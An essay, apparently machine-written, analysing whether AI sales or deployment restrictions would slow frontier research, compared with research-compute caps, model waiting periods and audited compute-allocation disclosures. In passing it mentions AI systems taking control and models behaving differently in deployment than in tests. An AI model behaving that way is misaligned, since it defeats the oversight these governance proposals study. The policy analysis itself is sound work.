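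Those dates already look too late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. Doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth a year, so if time horizons still tracked computing as they did at OpenAI, computing would have to grow tenfold a year too. Josh You estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so something other than money seems to have sped up progress.

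Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation for the faster pace of AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. That would make sense if Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

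The other possibility is that AI now does much of the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), citing METR, reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily evaluate the underlying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

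The effect of lost revenue depends on which explanation is right. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, developers will need ever larger budgets to continue it. If AI researchers caused it, a developer might keep improving its algorithms quickly with the chips it already has. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude that possibility from their model.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

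In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The difficulty is that developers usually introduce better algorithms and larger training runs together. Ho and colleagues therefore looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the algorithms stayed the same and only the amount of computing varied. This told them how much capability extra computing buys:

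capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

They estimated *k* at 0.168 and treated increases in *b* as algorithmic progress. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.3 units a year, so each year a developer needed about one-sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. If training compute were frozen but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, slightly more than half of the usual progress would continue.

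The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give different values of *k*, and the resulting estimates range from no efficiency gain to a 50-fold gain each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain using a different method.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that algorithms play a large role in AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Other developers had probably passed that level by 2025. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used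 more.

In Kaplan's data, capabilities also rise without better pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning can account for such gains, so a developer that couldn't afford a much larger pre-training run would still have other ways to improve its models.

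Research may still depend on money. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even a modest final run can use methods that a developer found through thousands of experiments, and Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing while it kept most of its runs below 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress may speed up even without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

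### Would algorithms keep improving on a smaller budget?

Many important algorithms were cheap to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing behind each. A quarter of them needed negligible computing. Researchers could still have made about half of them if a rule had limited each project to the computing that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

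Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks slower progress would probably be worth having, so he had no reason to want this conclusion. A loss of revenue would leave frontier developers with far more computing than the limits he considered would allow.

However, innovation is getting more expensive. Among projects that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Renting them for a year at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $26 million, which Anthropic spent on computing every six hours in the third quarter. Even a developer that had lost half its sales could afford any one project of this kind.

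The number of projects matters more. A developer whose research compute grows fivefold a year can double the number of typical experiments it runs each year, even though each one needs 2.5 times as much compute as the year before. If its compute grows only 2.5-fold, the number of experiments stays the same, and if growth is slower than that, the number falls.

Barnett also counted only the experiments that researchers reported for ideas that worked. Developers spend an unknown amount on failed ideas, and on checking whether an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one. His list leaves out reinforcement learning and everything that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep secret. So a successful idea costs more than he estimates, perhaps much more.

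Some algorithms also help less without large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run four times as efficient if it is 100,000 times larger. If runs stop growing, developers never get the larger gain. Davidson thinks this has little effect on measured algorithmic progress, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart. The missed gains could still add up over a slowdown of several years.

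On the other hand, Barnett expects that researchers with less money would run smaller experiments, abandon disappointing ones sooner and look for ideas that need less computing. A developer that had to cut its research by a tenth would presumably drop the least promising experiments first, so it would lose less than a tenth of its discoveries.

### A worked example

Suppose that each year computing power grows fivefold and algorithms become six times more efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 30-fold a year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, so the natural measure of progress is the logarithm of effective compute.

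If a developer's computing halves once and then resumes its old growth, the developer falls behind by the time it takes effective compute to double:

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 2.4 months.

It stays 2.4 months behind but doesn't fall any further, leaving aside any later jump from a compute overhang.

A lasting fall in growth has a larger effect. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year instead of 30-fold. Progress then runs at about 80% of its former speed (ln 15 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.8), so a capability that was four years away takes about five years to arrive.

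Both results assume that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. If algorithmic progress instead depended entirely on computing, losing half its computing would eventually set a developer back 5.2 months, the time computing takes to double when it grows fivefold a year. Slowing that growth to 2.5-fold a year would also slow algorithmic improvement, leaving progress at 57% of its former speed.

The middle column of the table uses an estimate for OpenAI, quoted by Whitfill and colleagues, in which research staff count for about two thirds of the input to algorithmic research and computing for a third. It assumes staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Computing still accounts for about 63% of algorithmic progress because it grows much faster than staff.

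| | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms partly dependent on computing | Algorithms wholly dependent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if computing halves once | 2.4 months | 4.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Speed of progress if computing grows 2.5-fold a year | 80% | 65% | 57% |
| Speed of progress if spending stops growing | 60% | 33% | 16% |

In the last row, computing still grows 1.3-fold a year because chips improve by that much per dollar, according to an estimate Barnett cites. In logarithmic terms, that is only about a sixth of the fivefold growth, and developers have to pay for the rest with larger budgets. This weakens Brundage's point about falling computing costs.

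The table illustrates how the quantities are related and is not a forecast. The effects in the right-hand columns would take time to appear, because developers would first use up ideas they had already tested. The first column is also sensitive to the sixfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress. Cutting the growth of computing to 2.5-fold would leave progress at 57% of its former speed if algorithms did not improve, and at 87% if they improved 50-fold a year.

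### From lost sales to lost time

In the earlier examples, requiring human approval for most agent actions reduced developers' sales by 30%. If that led to a one-time 30% cut in their research compute, the same calculation gives a delay of 1.3 to 2.7 months. Banning AI in several large professions reduced sales by 5%, which would mean a delay of about 6 to 12 days. Substitute funding would shorten these delays.

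The worked example also implies that *e*, the elasticity in the first section's formula, is roughly 0.3 to 0.6 for the year of the cut. After that, *e* falls to zero if spending grows as fast as before, because the developer is behind but progressing at its old speed. A rule would have to keep reducing the growth of research budgets to keep progress slow.

Restricting deployment could slow AI progress considerably. If the computing available for research grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold for three years, developers would have an eighth of the computing they would otherwise have had, and would be 7 to 16 months behind.

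These figures treat the industry as a single developer. If a restriction hurt only Anthropic, the company could still use methods that other developers published, and Google could keep advancing the frontier with advertising money. Fogelson and colleagues assume in their model that even developers on a fixed budget benefit from industry-wide improvements in chips and algorithms. A restriction on every developer would slow those shared improvements too.

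How much a given slowdown matters also depends on the capability in question. Fogelson and colleagues compare two programmers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, while the other wants to hand over the longest possible task. The first programmer gains less and less from extra computing power as the success rate approaches 100%, but the second keeps benefiting from larger models.

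Many dangers resemble the first programmer's case, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Slower growth in spending would delay crossing that threshold, but even a developer whose budget never grew would eventually reach it as long as chips and algorithms kept improving.

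## Could restricting sales speed up research, and would direct limits work better?

Restricting sales would at first leave a developer with more computing for research, although the delays given so far were calculated on the assumption that it would have less. The developer would still have the chips that had been serving its lost customers, would usually have to pay for them anyway, and could use them to run experiments instead. This is the most serious objection to slowing AI by restricting sales, because research could speed up for a year or two before any shortage of money slowed it down.

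### When chips move from customers to research

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses half for customers and half for research. A rule then halves customers' use. That frees 25 units, so research compute rises from 50 to 75 until the developer's existing computing contracts end. After that, the developer can afford less. If its purchases fall in proportion to its sales, it ends up with 50 units, 25 for customers and 25 for research.

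| | No rule | While contracts last | After they end | After they end, if investors replace half the lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Serving customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Research | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Eventual effect on progress | – | 1.4 to 3.0 months ahead | 2.4 to 5.2 months behind | None |

The amounts are relative to what the developer would have had without the rule, so the example also fits a growing company. The bottom row uses the method from the earlier worked example. The first figure in each range applies if algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to computing, and the second applies if their improvement depends entirely on computing.

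Investors could make a temporary gain for research permanent by replacing enough of the lost money. Research gains whenever the share of the lost money they replace is larger than the share of computing that doesn't serve customers, since the developer keeps buying computing but has fewer customers to use it. For example, if half of the computing doesn't serve customers, replacing half of the lost money leaves research with the computing it would have had anyway, and replacing more than half speeds up research.

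In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour includes AI systems as well as people. Under this formula, raising research compute 1.5-fold with the same labour would immediately make progress about 20% faster (1.5^0.45 ≈ 1.2), though the gain should shrink as researchers use up the easier ideas. But a developer could also use some of the spare chips to run more AI researchers, and if labour also rose 1.5-fold, progress would at first be 50% faster.

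There is some reason to think developers can move chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even if developers' total computing grows more slowly, they could keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share. Doing that today would mean turning away paying customers. If a restriction on sales had already freed some chips, developers could use those for training without losing further revenue.

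Restricting sales would speed up research less for a developer that already devotes most of its computing to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which customers use 19% of a developer's computing and capability research uses about two thirds. Halving customers' use and moving the freed computing to capability research would increase that research by about 14% and put the developer two weeks to a month ahead. The rule would speed up research permanently only if investors replaced about 80% of the lost revenue.

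Restricting sales in late 2026 might not have freed many chips for Anthropic to move to research. About half of its third-quarter computing bill went to capacity rented at short notice, which it could have given up if customers had left, though this capacity made up a smaller share of its chips. Anthropic also had more demand than it could easily serve. The objection that sales restrictions free up chips for research applies better to a developer with long computing contracts and no unmet demand.

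A short restriction is therefore the worst kind for slowing progress. If it ends before the developer has to sign its next contracts, the developer uses the spare chips for research and investors hardly change their long-term expectations. A permanent restriction should eventually slow research, but that may be too late if the capability people fear is close. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives team members' median forecasts of 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. If it arrives in 2027, developers will build it mostly with computing they have already reserved, and a sales restriction imposed now would be more likely to hasten it than delay it.

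### Models that only the developer can use

A deployment restriction can stop a developer from releasing a model to customers while still letting its own researchers use it. If every new model had to wait three months for approval, the developer could use it during that time to build the next one. METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for models' time horizons. At that rate, after three months the best internal model would have a time horizon about 1.8 times that of the newest model on sale.

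If sales were restricted, outsiders would know less about what AI can do, and fewer people would be in a position to object to how a developer was using it. They would still have some information, because California requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, as a reader noted in the comments on the AI Futures Project post. But they would learn much less from a developer's summary than from millions of customers trying the model themselves.

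Customers also discover failures that a laboratory's own tests miss. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it works for weeks on an unfamiliar company's files. In a related argument against stopping data-centre construction, Calero says that using weaker AI widely lets institutions find their weak points before stronger AI arrives. A ban in one profession would remove only a little of this evidence, because the same model would still be used elsewhere. Much more would be lost if most agents were banned, and agents are the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict from a conversation.

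The loss of evidence is a good reason to prefer requiring developers to report incidents over keeping a model off the market. It is a weaker reason to release a model that has failed a serious safety test, because the people exposed to it didn't agree to be part of the experiment.

### What happens when a limit ends

Calero describes the effect a compute overhang would have after a six-month pause on large training runs. By the end of the pause, a run of a given size costs less and better algorithms get more from it, so developers expect a higher return and invest more. Progress then speeds up and recovers some of the lost time.

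This matters because preparation does the most good shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, a period Calero calls a critical window. A pause that ends before the window opens may not lengthen it, and may even shorten it slightly if the catching-up happens then. He would rather slow progress throughout the window. But the longer a slowdown lasts, the more the overhang grows and the cheaper it becomes to reach the forbidden level of capability. More companies and countries can then do it, and each has more to gain from breaking the rule.

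*Cruxes for overhang*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests that developers with rapidly growing budgets may neglect efficient methods that take effort to find. A shortage of computing could push them towards those methods, some of which would also work in much larger training runs. Once computing became plentiful again, models could end up more capable than they would have been without the shortage.

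A lasting loss of revenue should leave a smaller overhang than a cap on research, because a company that had halved its computing would need a year or two to get new data centres after the restriction ended. Under a cap, a developer could use its chips to serve customers and move them to research almost as soon as the cap ended. If its capability research went from 5% of its computing back to 50%, that tenfold increase alone would be worth about eight months of progress at the rates in the earlier example.

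However, sales restrictions can cause unsold products to accumulate. Suppose a government bans AI from most office work for three years while developers keep improving it. When the ban ends, employers would get three years of improvements at once. Workers would have had more warning but much less experience with the intermediate models.

### Letting developers sell while limiting research

The AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite of a deployment restriction. Developers would have to use a minimum share of their computing, for example 70%, to serve external customers, and another 25% for safety research that they publish. Only 5% would remain for capability research, including training runs. Companies could keep earning money while doing less capability research. The project is tentative about these figures and wrote the proposals in about a week.

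The computing split is one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring developers to use all their computing to serve customers. Another is to let developers use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The project would pick this or the computing split, not both. Eventually it would prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors deciding whether a company stayed below it.

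Under the 70/25 split, the earlier developer with 100 units would give its customers 70 units instead of 50, so it could sell up to 40% more AI if there were enough demand. Capability research would fall from 50 units to 5. The project assumes that published safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as 5 more units of capability research would, so the effective cut is from 50 to 10. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would slow to about 48% of its former speed, whereas the sales restriction would temporarily raise it to 120%.

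The revenue that makes the fixed share attractive would also let developers keep buying chips, so research computing would grow even if it stayed at 10% of the total. If total computing quadrupled every year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's spending on it has grown, research would be back to 50 units after about 14 months. That would still be only a fifth of what it would have had without the rule, but a government that wanted to hold research at a particular level would have to keep lowering the permitted share.

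Another drawback, according to the project's own modelling, is that most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The project would rather have it later, when AI systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. A rule that keeps the newest models out of AI research has the opposite effect, with faster progress at first and slower progress later.

### How much delay the models predict

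In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a cap on capability research instead of separate minimums for customers and safety. They estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, so they would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

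Others favour a waiting period before a developer can use a new model for its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes a speed limit on AI improving itself among his principles for legislation. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects of such a wait.

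| Limit | What it delays | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
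| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. The waits slow progress only a little, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Delaying a single pre-training run slows progress almost not at all, because experiments continue in the meantime. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) nevertheless quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". He was comparing it with the lead of a few months that one American developer may have over another. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a given capability.

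elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate research caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since a cap takes effect immediately and a waiting period helps more in the long run. A sales restriction does neither, and the only early effect it can have on research compute is to increase it.

### How a developer could cheat

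A company under the 70/25 split could hide research among its sales. It might pay an outside firm to generate training data with its model and send the data back, or it might train its next model on records of customers' use. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on data from external use. Auditors with roughly an employee's access would check that the customers were real, and whistleblower protections would be a further safeguard.

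Safety research is harder to check, since an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. The project would therefore make developers publish the code and results. A company that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would then be paying for work that also benefited every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. But the requirement may also discourage useful safety work that would expose the company's best methods. The project would start with a 5% minimum, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the system was working.

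Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on research needs a reliable account of how all the chips are used. Even a waiting period fails if a developer can run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

The longer web version of the November proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), explains how to produce such an account. Developers would log every job, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took, and sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers and capability research. They might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor would check the results, and developers would eventually face legal liability for false figures.

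Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method isn't robust enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think better auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more. The same error would make a 5% limit nearly meaningless, because a company could use 11% and still appear to comply.

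Auditors also need a right of access. METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company could withdraw that access just when an audit threatened to limit its training. Another reader drew a comparison with banking, where the law gives examiners access that banks can't refuse. That seems a reasonable model, but it requires legislation, whereas a company can grant voluntary access immediately.

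### Calero's caps and taxes

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes limiting the amount of research computing directly, regardless of its share of total computing. Each company would have an annual cap on its research computing. Below the cap, it would pay a tax whose rate rose with use, and the tax would start at a level of use high enough to exempt small companies. A separate cap on each training run would prevent a developer from putting its whole allowance into one model.

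He uses both a cap and a tax because they suit different dangers. A cap makes sense if harm rises sharply beyond some level, as it might with biological weapons. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, and it lets companies keep doing the research they value most. Companies become willing to pay more as research becomes more productive, so a tax leaves less of an overhang than a cap, but its effect fades unless the government raises the rate.

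Under direct limits, developers could earn a higher cap by showing that they could manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to do safety research. A government could also tighten or loosen the limits as evidence came in. A revenue shortage is harder to adjust, because contracts signed years earlier determine when it affects research.

A developer could evade the limits by splitting itself into several companies, each with its own cap, or by describing research as inference. Calero would add up the computing of related companies and count outside services if their results helped the developer's research. Subtracting the computing used for customers from the total gives a rough check on research use, though it fails if the developer lies about its customers. The cap on single runs helps because a huge training run is harder to disguise than thousands of experiments.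 Even if every company complied, some progress would continue, since companies can learn from published research and those behind the frontier could keep catching up.

His proposed tax on deployment is meant to slow job losses. The rate rises with a model's capability because he assumes that stronger models replace workers while weaker ones help them. He would use this design only if the evidence supported that assumption. If job losses rose with total AI use instead, he would tax all use at the same rate, and if AI wasn't replacing workers, he wouldn't tax it. Regulators would struggle to measure capability, and companies could avoid a high rate by running open-weight models themselves.

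The deployment tax, like any deployment restriction, could free chips for research unless the government also capped research compute. With a cap, the spare chips could go to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that initially uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The total is committed in advance, so losing customers doesn't reduce it. In the model, moving computing from customers to safety gives safety researchers more to work with and doesn't change the dates of new capabilities.

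In Gan's baseline, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The model assumes that extra safety computing reliably reduces danger, which may be optimistic. Still, the results suggest that a sales restriction could reduce risk without slowing AI, as long as another rule governs how the spare chips are used.

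### Which approach has the better side effects?

A cap on research limits it directly, while a sales restriction affects it only through customers, investors and years of contracts. Nobody can say in advance whether a 30% loss of sales would cut research compute by 30%, leave it unchanged or temporarily raise it, so a legislator who wanted a particular delay would have little idea how severe to make the restriction. It is also hard to predict how algorithmic progress would respond to a research cap, but the cap's immediate effect would at least be to reduce research.

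Sales restrictions are sometimes easier to enforce than research caps, since an inspector can check a hospital's software without expert access to a secretive company. But there are many more hospitals than frontier developers, and enforcing limits on most office agents would require monitoring millions of users. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for checking what frontier developers do. Governments could track the movement of chips or build controls into them. However, unlike most sales restrictions, research caps give developers a reason to move their laboratories abroad.

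Users lose more from a sales restriction than from a direct limit. Under the 70/25 split, a hospital could still buy the best existing model, perhaps at a lower price because developers would have more capacity to sell, but it would wait longer for a better one. Under a sector ban, it would lose the existing model immediately, and if the ban slowed research, the better model would also arrive late. The comparison is closer when the existing model is harmful, because a patient who avoids a dangerous misdiagnosis benefits from the restriction whether or not it slows research.

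International competition complicates both approaches. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so an American limit could provide at most about a year of extra time unless China slowed down too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more confident that the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. Part of that advantage is being able to run more AI workers across the economy. Limiting research while still allowing sales would preserve this part, while a broad sales restriction would leave much of that computing unused and eventually reduce chip purchases.

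Either sales restrictions or direct limits could attract more political support. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), which also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. A proposal that lets developers keep selling may face less opposition from them and their customers. But sector bans have supporters such as the social workers who backed the Illinois law on therapy, whereas few professions would benefit immediately from a cap on training. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that support for "pacing" is fragile because nobody knows what it means in practice, and that politicians may adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready.

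Sales restrictions fit into existing law more easily than direct limits do, at least in fields that a government already regulates. One reader of the AI Futures Project post argued that no American statute clearly authorises limits on how a company divides its computing. The president's emergency economic powers look doubtful as a basis for such limits after the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that they don't permit peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act is mainly for increasing production, not restricting it. The reader estimated that passing a new law and completing the usual rule-making could take four to six years, which would be too late under some of the project's own forecasts. Others replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days and that the government had already given AI developers orders without a dedicated law. Both points are true, but courts can easily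 stop rules that rest on improvised powers.

### Honesty about the purpose

Someone who supports a medical-safety rule mainly because it will cost AI developers money, but argues for it only on the grounds of patient safety, is misleading people. Legislators can't properly weigh a policy's drawbacks if they don't know what it is for. The deception may also backfire, because developers would have good reason to distrust later safety proposals from the same people.

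A regulator that invented a safety justification for cutting AI revenue would also invite a legal challenge. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found that reason contrived. Courts are usually far more lenient about Congress's motives when it passes ordinary economic laws, so the risk is greater for a rule that an agency writes.

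The reply is that most of these rules have good reasons of their own. If an AI therapist gives dangerous advice, a state can protect patients from it, and doing so isn't dishonest just because some supporters also hope to slow AI progress. People often back laws for mixed reasons. One voter may support a carbon tax to protect the climate and another for the revenue, and neither deceives anyone as long as the tax's effects are public.

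This defence covers only as much restriction as the harm justifies. It would not cover keeping a diagnostic system off the market after it had passed a fair trial. Supporters could still openly argue that slower AI progress is worth the loss. They would then have to show that the lost sales would slow research, and explain why they weren't asking for a limit on research instead.
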